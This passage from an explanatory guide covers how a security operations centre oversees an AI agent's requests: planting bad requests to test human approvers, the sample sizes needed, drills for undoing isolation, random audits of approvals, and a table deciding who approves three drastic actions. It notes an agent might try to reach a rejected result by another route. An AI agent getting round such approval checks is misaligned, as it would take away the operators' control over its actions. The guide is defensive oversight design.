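A SOC could plant requests that analysts should reject, such as one to isolate a server during approved maintenance, with the reason to reject it visible in the evidence. If the analyst approves it, the software must block the action and explain the mistake. The SOC should stop planting requests during a real attack, because each one takes time away from the defence.

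The number of planted requests matters more than managers may expect. The table shows the range of true detection rates that would be compatible with an 80% score, at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Planted requests | Caught | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Ten tests are too few to reliably distinguish a good approver from one who decides by coin toss. Even an approver who catches all of 30 planted requests could miss about one in ten in the long run.

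Comparing individuals takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The increase follows a standard formula:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the current reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many tests. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many tests. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining.

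Few SOCs could reach these numbers for each analyst. The airport planted images in about 3% of bags. At that rate, an analyst who handles 20 requests a night would need 167 shifts to see 100 planted ones. A SOC can get a useful estimate sooner by combining the whole team's results, but that estimate describes the approval step, not any one analyst. It could also plant more bad requests, but analysts who see one every night may be more alert than usual.

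Reviewers must not be able to tell planted requests from real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small, as they estimate that without such misaligned items, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%. A SOC's planted requests could be much easier to spot, for example if they named a computer that doesn't exist, so the SOC should adapt them from the agent's real past mistakes.

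The SOC should plant correct requests as well, or an approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because it planted only threats. Covert tests are still necessary, because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image, and analysts could make the same mistake.

### Timing reversals and auditing approvals

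Planted requests test whether approvers notice a mistake, but not whether staff can undo one. To test that, the SOC can isolate a spare laptop without telling the shift and separately record how long staff take to notice the isolation, decide what to do and reconnect the laptop. If they take three hours to notice and two minutes to reconnect it, a faster undo command would save at most two minutes.

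The drill should also check that later work survived, as in the file experiments, and should sometimes require staff to use the emergency route. A company shouldn't treat one successful drill as proof, because even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Companies also need to audit approvals. Refusals attract attention because someone wanted the action, but an auditor who looks only at refusals will miss every harmful request that was approved. The auditor should investigate a random sample of approvals without first seeing what the approver decided. If 3% of approvals were wrong, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% were wrong, the chance would be about 10%. Auditors should review every approval of a rare, drastic action and sample the rest.

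### Decisions for the three actions

With these safeguards, the company can settle during the day most of the questions that would otherwise come up at 2 a.m. The table assumes that the vendor has disclosed the agent's known weaknesses.

| | (a) Isolate the sales laptop | (b) Disable the administrator's account | (c) Send the blocking rule to 40,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The head of security, through the limits | The analyst, with an engineer if it is unclear what uses the account | The head of security for the 300 test computers, and the analyst and an engineer for the rest |
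| **When** | In advance, with a review every three months | That night, after trying to phone the administrator, while the agent ends the suspicious session | In advance for the test group, and for the rest once enough test computers have run the rule without a fault |
| **How it is stopped** | The analyst halts the agent, or the cap does so after five laptops | The analyst rejects the request, and the agent may not seek the same result another way | The release halts if test computers stop reporting, and the analyst or engineer can halt it sooner |
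| **How it is undone** | The laptop reconnects after an hour, or earlier if the analyst releases it | An engineer re-enables the account, through the emergency route if necessary, and reruns failed jobs | The rule expires after an hour, and technicians repair computers that cannot start |
| **Who answers** | The head of security for the limit, and the analyst for how they handled the alert | The analyst for the decision, and the head of security for the time and information available | The engineer for the test, the analyst for judging the threat, and the head of security for the release procedure |
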